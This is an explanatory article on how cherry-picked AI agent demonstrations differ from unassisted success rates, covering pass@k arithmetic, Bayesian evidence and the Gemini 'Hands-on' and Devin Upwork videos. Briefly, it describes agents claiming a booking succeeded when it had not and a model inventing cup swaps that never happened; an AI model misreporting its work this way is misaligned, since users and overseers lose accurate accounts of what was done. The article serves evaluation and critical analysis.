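# Cherry-picked AI agent demonstrations and unassisted success rates

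## What a demonstration shows and what a success rate measures

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, code editor or command line. Companies that build agents often introduce them with a demonstration, which is a video, project or written example meant to show what the system can do. Two early and much-discussed demonstrations of AI systems are Google's "Hands-on with Gemini" video of December 2023 and the March 2024 video of Devin, a coding agent, taking on a job from the freelance site Upwork.

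A demonstration is one or a few attempts that someone chose to publish. A success rate is the share of attempted tasks that an agent completes to a stated standard, counting every attempt. Buyers usually want to know the success rate but are shown a demonstration. The gap between the two depends on curation, which is any human choice that makes the published result better than a typical attempt. Cherry-picking is the best-known form.

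### What counts as an unassisted success

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of "an agent" as a test of both together, and the scaffold can greatly affect the success rate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran one model, Devstral-2, in two scaffolds on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repairs that automated tests grade. It solved 63.5% of them in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. Computing resources can also affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least resources.

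An agent works unassisted if people give it the task and a working environment, then give it no further input until it stops. Anything a person does during the run is an intervention, whether a hint, a fix, a restart or an approval. Some interventions, such as completing a website's check for a human user or dealing with a server crash, have little to do with the agent's ability. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) would permit such help if the experimenters record when, why and how they stepped in, because otherwise a headline result can overstate how much the agent did alone.

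Defining the "stated standard" in a success rate needs as much care as counting the successes. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation is in the airline's database, which the message doesn't prove.

### Forms of curation

Curation takes several forms, and one video can combine them. The examples here are invented.

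- Choosing the task: a company tries its shopping agent on forty online shops and films the one where checkout works.
- Choosing the best run: the agent attempts the same booking nine times, and the company publishes the sixth.
- Cutting or speeding up the footage: a job that took four hours becomes a ninety-second clip, without the stretch in which the agent reinstalled the same package eleven times.
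- Prompts the viewer does not see: on screen a user types "plan my trip", while the instructions the agent received ran to two pages and named the hotel.
- Human help during the run: an engineer deletes a corrupted file off camera and the agent carries on.
- A caption that goes beyond the footage: the title is "Agent builds a working online shop", and the footage shows a home page loading, with nobody placing an order.

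Selection, hidden help, editing and inflated captions mislead viewers in different ways. When a company only chooses among tasks or runs, the filmed success is real, but the viewer doesn't know how many attempts were made. Hidden prompts and off-camera help are worse in one respect, because a person did part of the work and the agent may never have succeeded unassisted. Editing mostly hides time and wasted effort. An inflated caption changes what counts as success. No formula can correct for an intervention such as an engineer deleting a file, but the effect of selection alone is easy to calculate and is larger than most people would guess.

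### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and that one attempt has no bearing on the next. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that every attempt succeeds is

pass^k = p^k.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the usual method of estimating pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The measure suits programming, where a developer can generate many candidate programs and use tests to find one that works. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, for work in which every customer should get the same treatment.

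An agent with p = 0.14 succeeds about once in seven attempts. Twenty attempts all fail with probability 0.86^20, or about 0.05, so a company that lets the agent try twenty times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one success to film. Even five attempts give it a 53% chance. But the probability of three successes in a row is 0.14^3, or about 0.3%. An agent that is nearly certain to produce a good video in twenty attempts is therefore also nearly certain to fail a customer who needs it to work three times in a row. A much weaker agent, with p = 0.01, needs about 300 attempts for the same 95% chance of a video, which is not many if each attempt takes minutes and runs unattended.

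An evaluator has to estimate p from n runs, of which c succeeded. Using c/n as p in the formulas gives slightly wrong answers. With 3 successes in 20 runs, for example, it gives a pass@5 of 55.6%. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of five runs among the twenty that contain at least one success, which is 60.1%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that the shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. It overestimates pass^k, which makes an agent look more dependable than it is, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

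### When attempts are linked or tasks differ in difficulty

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, but a company preparing a video has an incentive to make them dependent. If an engineer rewrites the prompt after each failure, the tenth attempt has a better chance than the first, and a filmable success comes sooner than the formula predicts. Attempts can also share a cause of failure. If a website blocks the agent's browser, twenty attempts provide little more information than one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox-Bench, a benchmark of 507 business tasks in which the databases and tools are reset before every attempt so that nothing carries over.

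Differences in difficulty between tasks matter more. An agent that averages 35% may succeed 35% of the time on every task, or it may do some tasks well and others badly. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which three quarters of the tasks have a success chance of 0.2 and one quarter a chance of 0.8, for an average of 0.35. Putting 0.35 into the formulas for five attempts gives a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. Calculating each kind of task separately and then averaging gives 75% and 8%. Retrying succeeds on fewer tasks than the pooled average implies, because many attempts go to tasks that are likely to fail again. Long streaks of successes are far more common than the pooled average implies, because they happen on the easy tasks.

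Real agents show the same pattern more strongly. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on all 500 repairs, and Li and colleagues ran 18 models twenty times on each business task. The table compares their measurements with what the simple formulas would give if every task were equally hard.

| Agent or model | k | Single-attempt success rate | pass@k, measured | pass@k, equal difficulty | pass^k, measured | pass^k, equal difficulty |
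|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Li and colleagues) | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | over 99.9% | 10.9% | under 0.001% |

The contrast is starkest for Qwen, which solved about nine tasks in ten at least once in twenty attempts but solved only about one in nine every time. Li and colleagues call this a discovery-reliability gap. The gap is smaller for stronger systems but does not disappear. Claude Opus 5, the best model in their comparison, succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all twenty times.

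When tasks vary in difficulty, rerunning a demonstration may not reveal how often the agent fails. In the extreme case, an agent always solves 14% of tasks and never solves the rest. Retrying a task then gains nothing, but a company that tries twenty different tasks, picked at random from a large pool, still has a 95% chance of finding one the agent can solve, by the same calculation as before. The company can then demonstrate that task live as often as anyone likes. An outsider who reruns only that task will see it succeed every time and learn nothing about the other 86%. Detecting this kind of selection requires new tasks of a similar sort because, as Milletarì and Kundu put it, more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

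Picking the best run can also inflate a benchmark score, though much less than it inflates a demonstration, because averaging over 500 tasks evens out most of the luck. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings through the benchmark ten times each. A combination's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between passes, which is enough to create the appearance of a small improvement over a rival. On a single task, picking the best of ten attempts raises the chance of having a success to show from 14% to 78%.

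### What one success is evidence for

A viewer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to learn from a video of one success. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a viewer considers only two possible success rates for an agent, 15% and 90%, and thinks them equally likely.

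Suppose first that an outsider names a task in advance, the agent's first attempt counts whatever happens, and that attempt succeeds. The 90% agent succeeds with probability 0.90 and the 15% agent with probability 0.15, so the likelihood ratio is 6, and the viewer's confidence that the agent is the strong one rises from 50% to 86%. Success on three such tasks gives a ratio of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 and raises that confidence above 99%.

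Now suppose the company could make up to twenty attempts in private and publish one success. The 90% agent would almost certainly produce a video, and the 15% agent would produce one with probability 1 − 0.85^20, or 96%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.04, so the viewer's confidence that the agent is the 90% one rises from 50% to 51%. The footage may be identical to that of the pre-announced attempt.

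Usually the viewer does not know the number of attempts and has to average over guesses. Someone who thinks one, five and twenty attempts equally likely arrives at about 63%, and nearly all of the change in their estimate comes from the possibility that the company made few attempts. Fixing the task in advance does not help if the company can still retry it twenty times in private, so the number of attempts has to be fixed too.

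The number of attempts behind a demonstration is more informative than the video. If a company keeps trying until its agent succeeds and then discloses the number of attempts, a success on the first attempt favours a 90% success rate over a 15% rate by 6 to 1. A first success on the second attempt slightly favours the 15% rate, because a 90% agent fails once and then succeeds 9% of the time, while a 15% agent does so 13% of the time. If the first success comes on the seventh attempt, the 90% rate is practically ruled out.

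*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) presents an economic model in which a persuader runs experiments in private, each at some cost, and shows only the favourable results to a decision maker who knows the results are selected. Persuasion can still work if the decision maker insists on enough favourable results, because a persuader with a weak case expects too many failures before reaching that number and gives up. The required number rises as experiments get cheaper or as the persuader has more to gain. If there is a limit on how many results can be shown, a persuader with high enough stakes cannot convince the decision maker. A product launch looks like that last case, because attempts are often cheap, the stakes are high and the video has room for only one or two successes.

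*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who runs experiments and chooses which results to publish. In this model, hidden experiments damage the sender's credibility only when the observer does not know how many the sender could have run. If everyone knows the maximum, the sender can run that many and publish them all, which proves that nothing is missing. The paper's example is drug testing, where companies must register some trials beforehand and report them, but sometimes conceal or delay the results of later, unregistered trials. A company demonstrating an agent could similarly announce a list of tasks and a number of attempts before the first run.

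### Feasibility and reliability

An honest, unassisted success establishes feasibility, meaning that the agent can do the task. Reliability means that it usually does, and a single success is weak evidence of that. In the Bayesian comparison, one success hardly distinguishes an agent with a 15% success rate from one with a 90% rate. Kapoor and colleagues state that when the underlying chance of success is low, a one-off success may be informative about feasibility but provide little information about a typical attempt.

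Sometimes it is enough to know that a task is feasible. A security team deciding whether to prepare for automated break-ins should care if an agent has managed one, even after nineteen failures, because an attacker can also retry. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar case for small, expensive, hands-on trials, arguing that what an agent can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be common, and that a best-case result gives institutions some warning.

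Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents need to be more reliable when they have more autonomy. An agent that handles 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable running alone. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Their overall reliability score, which also covers how well an agent handles reworded instructions and can tell when it has failed, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially.

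How useful an occasionally successful agent is depends largely on how well the user can check its work. If there is an easy and reliable test for success, a low success rate is tolerable, because the user can run the agent twenty times and keep the attempt that passes. A company making a video has such a test, because its employees watch every take, but its customers often don't. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts on their business tasks ended cleanly, after the agent had made valid changes to the records, with no obvious sign of failure. Under those conditions, a customer who runs an agent with a 14% success rate twenty times gets, on average, about three good results and seventeen bad ones, and has to work out which are good.

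## Google's "Hands-on with Gemini" video, December 2023

Google introduced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a six-minute film titled "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI". A multimodal model can take in pictures or sound as well as text. In the film, Gemini answered one question after another as an assistant, rather than working alone on a long task as an agent would. The film is still among the best-documented cases of curation, because Google published an account of the prompting the same day, which journalists could compare with the film.

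### What viewers saw

In the video, a man draws on a piece of paper while a voice, apparently Gemini's, identifies a squiggly line, then a bird, then a duck once there is water around it. He squeezes a blue rubber duck, and the voice says it will float. He lays down a world map, and the voice suggests a game of guessing countries. He crumples the map into a ball, hides it under one of three cups and shuffles them, and the voice picks the right cup. He makes a few silent hand gestures, and the voice says he is playing rock, paper, scissors.

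Business Today's *What the duck! Google Gemini multi-modal demo is freaky* (2023) and Boing Boing (2023) described the video similarly before the controversy began. Boing Boing said Gemini would overtake ChatGPT if the released product was as powerful as the video suggested. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, shared the video with the comment that the best way to understand Gemini was to see it in action.

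### What Google gave the model

*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's developer blog, describes "some of the prompting approaches" behind the film. It is a guide for developers, not a full transcript, but it includes counterparts to most of the well-known segments.

For rock, paper, scissors, Chen first gave Gemini photographs of a hand one at a time. Gemini described the open hand correctly, mistook the fist for someone knocking on a wooden door, and read two extended fingers as the number two. It named the game only when Chen put all three photographs into one prompt and added, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game."

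In the planets segment of the film, the man shows sketches of the sun, Saturn and Earth and asks whether the order is correct. Chen's written prompt had an extra sentence telling Gemini to consider the distance from the sun and explain its reasoning, which revealed the kind of order he meant. For the rubber duck segment, according to BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Gemini received a still image of the duck and a question about its material, followed by a typed message explaining that the duck squeaked when squeezed.

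Gemini appears to show the most initiative in the film's map game segment, where the man asks it to come up with a game based on what it sees. Chen's prompt, however, included the rules: Gemini would think of a country and give a clue that fit only that country, and the player would point at a map. The prompt also included a sample round about Greenland, with one wrong guess and one right one. Gemini then wrote its own clue about Australia and correctly judged two guesses from stills of a finger pointing at the map. The BBC concluded that Gemini had not invented the game. Google may also have run the prompt heard in the film and got the idea that way, but no such run appears in Chen's post.

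The post also does not cover the duck drawing that opens the film. Because of that omission, TechCrunch doubted whether the interaction had happened as shown. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the duck-drawing demonstration was still at the research stage, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023).

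The cup trick had the most elaborate preparation. Chen numbered the positions 1 to 3 and introduced a notation for their contents, starting from "empty, empty, ball". He then gave Gemini two worked turns:

1. Stills of cups 2 and 3 changing places, with the text "Swap: 2 and 3" and the new state "empty, ball, empty".
2. Stills of cups 1 and 2 changing places, with the text "Swap: 1 and 2" and the new state "ball, empty, empty".

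For the third turn, Chen gave Gemini only the stills and the word "Swap:". Gemini correctly filled in "1 and 3" and the state "empty, empty, ball". It was completing a written pattern in which the only visual task was to identify the swapped cups from the stills, not watching a shuffle as viewers believed.

Chen wrote that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" and that it was sometimes confused by a fake-out, in which two empty cups change places. The published example does not test fake-outs, because the ball moves in all three swaps.

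### The disclaimers and Google's defence

Google disclosed part of this in the video and its YouTube description. According to Business Today, text at the start of the video said that Google had been "showing it a series of images" and that these were some of its favourite interactions, which is an admission that they were selected. Kelley Drye, a law firm, records a second on-screen notice, "Sequences shortened throughout", and a sentence in the YouTube description that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". Viewers had to click "more" to see that sentence and the link to Chen's post. None of these notices mentioned typed prompts, hints, worked examples or a voice added later.

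Parmy Olson of Bloomberg asked Google how it had made the video, and a spokesperson said it had done so by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". In a passage that OSnews quotes, Olson reported that the demonstration was not carried out in real time or by voice. Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity* adds that the researchers picked the best interactions and edited them together with a synthesised voice.

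Google staff largely defended the video. Oriol Vinyals, a research vice president at Google DeepMind, wrote on 7 December that "all the user prompts and outputs in the video are real, shortened for brevity". He added that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* argued that this phrase was incompatible with the label "hands-on". Four days after Vinyals's post, Sissie Hsiao, who ran Google's assistant products, called the video "completely real" at a conference, according to *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023).

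Google's defence establishes that Gemini wrote the answers, which TechCrunch accepted even though it called the video fake. This matters because recognising a game from three photographs was impressive for a model in late 2023.

The "for brevity" explanation is less convincing for the prompts. The BBC reports that the voiceover came directly from the written prompts, so the spoken words may well be genuine, but they could still be incomplete. If Google cut the remark about distance from the sun, viewers heard a harder question than the one Gemini answered. The notice on YouTube said that outputs had been shortened but did not mention shortening the prompts. Vinyals later posted a recording in which Gemini answered the planets question without that remark, though the set-up described Gemini as an expert on planets and instructed it to consider the sequence of objects. The Decoder reports that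 some Google employees also objected internally, and that one complained that the video gave an unrealistic picture of how easy it was to get impressive results.

Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays, but not by how much, so viewers could not tell a two-second pause from a two-minute one. The defence fails for speech and live video because Gemini received no audio or moving pictures during these interactions. The accuracy of its typed answers does not show whether it could have followed a conversation.

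The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, later raised the same points, asking whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how quickly. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) reports that Google agreed in September 2024 to remove the standalone video from search results and keep it viewable alongside the explanatory post. The watchdog closed the case without ruling on the merits.

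### How much the conditions mattered

Google published no failure rate for any segment. Chen's "won't always" would be true of a model that fails one time in twenty or nineteen times in twenty. People outside Google can therefore describe how the film's conditions differed from real use, but they can't state the difference as a percentage.

Later research suggests that the conditions mattered for the cups, though they may have been a detail for the rubber duck. A reader commenting under Tom's Hardware's report argued that they did not matter, because Gemini did the reasoning and Google had left out only the steps that turn speech into text and video into stills. This is a better defence than the ones Google offered.

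*MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) tested models on a three-cup game of ten swaps, shown either as text ("1 swap 2") or as one picture per swap. OpenAI's GPT-4o found the ball in 98.2% of the text games but only 36.6% of the picture games, where guessing gives 33.3%. It could identify the swap in any single picture perfectly. When the researchers had it translate every picture into text first and then work from the text, its score rose to 98.2%. Chen's notation also made Gemini write down each swap before updating the ball's position. The results show that a notation can raise a model from near guessing to near-perfect play, but they don't estimate Gemini's failure rate, because Gemini in 2023 was a different model and had only three swaps to follow.

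### Outside recreations

A true independent rerun was impossible in December 2023. Google did not identify the model in the film, as TechCrunch complained, and most observers assumed it was Gemini Ultra, which Google had not yet released. DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* tested Google's chatbot Bard on one of Chen's questions, about which of two toy cars was more aerodynamic, and Bard chose the wrong car. Bard ran on the weaker Gemini Pro, so its answer is weak evidence about the film.

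A YouTuber called Greg Technology recreated the demo with a rival model, GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. He connected it to a camera and a microphone and filmed himself talking to it. Android Authority's *YouTuber uses GPT-4 Vision to do Google's Gemini demo actually in real-time* (2023) covered the result on 12 December, six days after Google's launch. GPT-4V recognised hand gestures, a drawing of a duck and a game of rock, paper, scissors. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-4V user remade Google’s deceptive Gemini AI demo without editing cheats* noted an obvious pause before each spoken reply, which Google had trimmed from its own video.

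Greg Technology also released the code, now called *Sagittarius*, so that others could check it. Tom's Guide's *YouTuber recreates 'faked' Google Gemini video* describes installing it on a laptop within minutes and finding that it identified gestures, a glass coffee cup, and a book, including its title and author. Neither report describes a successful cup game. The remake was also a short video made in an unknown number of attempts, but outsiders could run its code on objects they chose, which they could not do with Google's demonstration.

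A second builder, Julien De Luca, set stricter rules, requiring real-time streamed video, spoken questions and answers, and no touching of the interface. GPT-4V accepted only individual images, so his program had to send it a series of screenshots, according to Geeky Gadgets. The trouble with Google's film was that people chose the frames afterwards and wrote text to go with them, not that it used stills, which software can take automatically while a person talks.

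### When the implied ability arrived

In May 2024, Google showed something close to the film's premise with Project Astra, a prototype assistant that watched through a camera and talked. Google again played a recorded film at its developer conference, a day after OpenAI had demonstrated the similar GPT-4o live, as Gizmodo Australia (2024) pointed out. But the labelling had improved. Google DeepMind states on its *Project Astra* page that it shot every demonstration in one continuous take and in real time. Visitors could also try Astra at a booth, where it handled speech and live video together, according to Google's *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates*. A journalist recounts a session there in Tom's Guide's *I just played Pictionary with Google’s Project Astra*.

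Customers waited longer, until fifteen months after the video. Google began rolling out live camera conversations in its Gemini app in March 2025, according to *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing* (Sheth, 2025). By late May, the feature had reached all Android and iPhone users, including non-paying users, according to 9to5Google (2025).

*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) tested models on the cup trick, using twelve-second videos in which three identical cups change places five times. Gemini 3 Pro found the ball in 34% of them, about the rate expected from guessing. It often wrote a fluent list of swaps, some of which had never happened. It had scored 80% on real recordings of cup games, but its score fell to 36% once Liu and Lee removed clips with transparent or distinctive cups. An older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved all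 of Cohen and Mooney's picture games, so going from prepared stills to moving video was still a large step for Google's models two years after the "Hands-on" video.

Other companies' models have since solved the cup game. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 68.2% of a filtered set of real cup games correctly and GPT-6.1 answered 92.5%. These models reason at some length before they reply, whereas Gemini in Google's video names the cup at once. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, found that GPT-6 Sol scored 84% on five-swap cup videos with reasoning and 30% without it. They also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the game, and it then solved all the five-swap videos while answering at once. On videos with sixteen swaps it scored only 37%, close to guessing, while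 a version with an altered architecture scored 91%.

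## Devin's Upwork video, March 2024

Cognition, a months-old start-up, introduced Devin on 12 March 2024 and presented it as able to complete a job alone. The best-known evidence was a video of Devin taking on a job from Upwork, where clients post work and freelancers bid for it. Critics had no companion post like Google's to compare with the video, but anyone could pause it repeatedly to read the job post, the chat with Devin and the files Devin was editing.

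### What Cognition claimed

In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2024), called Devin a "tireless, skilled teammate" and gave seven examples of its work. Wu introduced the last one by writing that the company had tried giving Devin "real jobs on Upwork and it could do those too". The launch announcement, as quoted in Orosz's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, went a little further, saying that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork".

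Cognition made its boldest claims alongside the video, which it called "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. The company claimed that Devin could "make money taking on messy Upwork tasks", as quoted in ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*. It also told viewers they would watch Devin get paid for work, according to Carl Brown, a developer who later critiqued the video in detail.

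Some news sites repeated the claim as fact. Newser's *AI Is Coming for This Job Next* told freelancers to be wary because Devin had "successfully completed a paid task on Upwork". A VentureBeat report shared on Slashdot said the start-up had demonstrated that Devin could handle Upwork projects. In 2025, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, an account of a user trial at the research lab Answer.AI, still described the video as showing Devin complete an Upwork bounty "without human intervention".

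Orosz was more doubtful within days of the launch. Outsiders had only videos and the accounts of people with early access, and Devin looked to him like a work-in-progress prototype. He pointed out that Devin solved only about one in seven of the software issues in a benchmark, according to Cognition's own figures. He also suggested that Cognition had a motive to overclaim, because Microsoft's GitHub Copilot already dominated the market for coding assistants at $20 a month and a newcomer had to promise to replace programmers to get noticed.

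By 31 March, Cognition was seeking a valuation of $2 billion (Mollman, 2024, *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation*). Santo (2024), who presents the podcast Changelog News, credited the Upwork video with much of the attention and money Cognition received. That is hard to establish because Cognition released the video together with six other examples and a record benchmark score.

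### Brown's analysis

Brown runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs. He has worked as a developer for more than 37 years, including at Amazon, IBM and Sun Microsystems, according to Larson in *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing*. In April 2024 he posted the video "Debunking Devin", in which he went through Cognition's footage frame by frame. He compared what the client asked for with what Devin did, then did the job himself.

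The client wrote in the job post that they wanted to "make inferences with the models in this repository", which meant running already trained computer-vision models on new pictures of roads to find damage. They asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS". The deliverable was therefore a document that would let the client run the models on a server rented from Amazon. The client also asked bidders for an estimate.

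Cognition gave Devin only the first of these sentences and told it to "figure it out", according to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*. Devin never received the request for instructions or the mention of Amazon's servers. It began running the models itself and finished with a report on the results.

Brown then looked at the repository, the public folder of code that the client had linked to. Its README, the file that explains how to use the code, contained nearly everything the client needed. The code was old, but Brown found that the README's steps still worked after he changed one line. Someone could do the job with little or no programming by running the repository's scripts, noting the change and writing up the steps for an Amazon server.

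Devin nevertheless did a lot of programming. In the most impressive part of the video, it finds and fixes errors that appear to be in someone else's code but are in files Devin had written itself. Brown discovered this when he searched the repository for the files on screen and could not find some of them. He recalls in his newsletter (Brown, 2025) that this surprised him, because he had thought it reasonable to expect a language model to debug existing code.

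He also criticised the quality of the work. Devin wrote its own low-level loop to read a file when Python's standard tools would have done the job. It also ran a command that takes the first five lines of a file and then the last five of those, which is the same as taking the first five. To a viewer who doesn't program, this looks like hard work. Tangermann quotes Brown in *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* as saying that all of it "makes it look like Devin accomplished a lot of stuff".

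The video made the job look quick, but the timestamps in Devin's chat window ran over many hours and into the next day. ITPro gives Devin's time as six hours and Brown's as 36 minutes, which 80 Level rounds to about 30. The comparison is rough. The timestamps show when messages arrived, so the six hours could include time Devin spent waiting for a person or a download. Brown was an experienced developer who had already studied the video, and he was producing what the client wanted, which Devin was not. Even so, the tenfold difference is large enough that Devin would probably still be slower after correcting for these factors.

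In Brown's test, a human redid the job, which shows how much work the job required but not how often Devin would succeed at it. Devin was in early access with a waiting list, so most outsiders could not test it on the full job post. ITPro's statement that third parties could not replicate the results therefore fits the later user trials better than the Upwork job.

80 Level also describes a second YouTube critique, by Felipe of the channel Computer Vision Engineer, and calls him the creator of the task. If he was the client, he would know best what the job required and whether anyone was paid for it. But 80 Level offers no evidence that he was, and neither ITPro nor Tangermann mentions it, so it is safer to treat him as a specialist commenting on the video. The objection that Devin missed the point of the job holds either way, because the client's request is visible on screen.

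Critics of the video accused Cognition of picking a favourable task, changing the task and misdescribing the result. The evidence for each charge differs a good deal, though people tend to group them all under the word "fake".

### Did Cognition pick a favourable task?

Devansh, a machine-learning engineer cited by 80 Level, noticed that a search box in the video contained the words "road damage" and concluded that Cognition had cherry-picked the job to show Devin at its best. prog.world's *Devin AI* places the search at 3 minutes 48 seconds and adds that choosing a task this way is very common practice.

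The search shows that Cognition didn't pick the job at random, but it is weaker evidence of why Cognition picked this one. An engineer may have searched for computer-vision jobs because Devin was good at them, or may have already chosen this job and searched for its subject to find it again on camera. If Cognition wanted a job that Devin would find easy, this was an odd choice, because Devin took a long detour instead of following a README that would have saved it most of the work.

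Wu's post does not say how many jobs Cognition tried before this one, so readers cannot tell how much the choice of job made Devin look better. Wu wrote of "jobs" in the plural, so Cognition may have tried others, but the post shows only one.

Some critics also held Cognition to a promise that is hard to find in its launch material. prog.world complains that Cognition chose the task while advertising an AI programmer that could do anything. Wu made a narrower claim, that Devin had tried some real jobs on Upwork and could do them. One carefully chosen job would be consistent with most of that claim if Devin succeeded at it.

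### Did Cognition change the task?

The evidence is much stronger here because viewers can compare the job post with the prompt. Cognition left the sentence that defined the deliverable out of the prompt. The client asked for instructions for an Amazon server, and Devin did not produce them.

The change did not obviously make the work easier. Brown's 36 minutes suggest that the original job was small, and running the models and reporting the results may well have taken more work than writing instructions. But the new task was much better suited to a video, since pictures of damaged roads are more interesting than a list of commands. It was also harder to fail, because the client had asked for a particular document, while "figure it out" set no standard for what Devin had to deliver, so many plausible outputs could pass as success.

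ITPro writes that Devin took six hours to fail to do the job, which is a little unfair because nobody asked Devin for instructions. 80 Level blames the company and describes the episode as a human mistake. On that reading, the video doesn't show whether Devin could have done the client's job, because Devin never attempted it.

That defence of Devin weakens Cognition's claim. Working out what a client wants is a large part of freelance work, and 80 Level calls it the most important part of this job. In the video, a person found the job and decided, wrongly, which part of the post mattered. A software engineer working independently would have read the whole post, or at least asked what the client wanted delivered. The edited video also shows only a few minutes of a run that lasted hours, so viewers cannot confirm that Devin worked unassisted after the first prompt.

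It is unknown whether Cognition cut the sentence deliberately, but the effect on someone who watched without pausing was the same either way. Carelessness is more likely, because a company trying to deceive its viewers would have been unwise to show them the full job post.

### Was the caption false?

Brown most harshly criticized the description Cognition attached to the video. Tangermann quotes him calling Devin's work "kind of impressive" but the promise that viewers would see it get paid "just a lie". Santo quotes Brown as saying he made his own video because the company had lied in the description, many people had repeated the lie uncritically, and non-technical people had come to believe that AI might soon replace programmers.

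Cognition described the same footage in several ways, and they are not equally wrong.

| Where Cognition made the claim | Claim | Does the footage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Caption in Wu's launch post | Devin "writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model" and compiles a report | Yes |
| Sentence above that caption | Cognition gave Devin real Upwork jobs and it could do them | Only that the job post was real |
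| Launch announcement | Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork" | No |
| Text accompanying the video | Devin makes money on Upwork, and viewers will watch it get paid | No |

The first caption is accurate, even on the point that surprised Brown, since Devin did write code and then debug it. Someone at Cognition evidently knew how to describe the footage correctly. The claims lower in the table depend on events that the video does not show. To be paid on Upwork, a freelancer has to win the job, deliver the work and have the client accept it, and Devin had not produced the deliverable.

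Devin may still have earned money on Upwork. Cognition could have completed other jobs off camera, and a contract record or a statement from a satisfied client would have proved it. But Cognition offered this video as the proof, and the text accompanying it falsely promised that viewers would see Devin get paid. Brown calls this a lie, which implies that the writer knew it was false. The writer could have been an enthusiastic marketer who didn't follow the details, and the engineers who built Devin may have had no say in the wording. Cognition was responsible for the text in either case.

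The caption may have misled more people than the change of task did, because most people who heard about the video probably never checked it. Newser reported that Devin had completed a paid task and that the assignment was to assess road damage. Both claims follow Cognition's presentation and contradict the job post.

### Cognition's reply and the case for Devin

Cognition seems never to have answered Brown point by point. The nearest thing to a reaction was reported on 18 April 2024 in Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer. An item headed "Devin reversing ambitious claims" said the company was toning down expectations. The item's summary does not connect the change with Brown's video. It also mentions that an open-source tool had outperformed Devin, which would have been another reason to lower expectations. In January 2025, Answer.AI published a trial in which Devin succeeded at three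 of twenty tasks. ITPro then asked Cognition for comment but had received none when it published.

ITPro found that Cognition advised users to start with small tasks such as simple bugs, choose tasks they already knew how to do, and tell Devin how to check its work. The road-damage prompt did nearly the opposite, giving Devin one sentence of a client's request and no test for success. Cognition's advice may fairly describe a useful tool, but it is far from describing an agent that earns money by itself on messy jobs.

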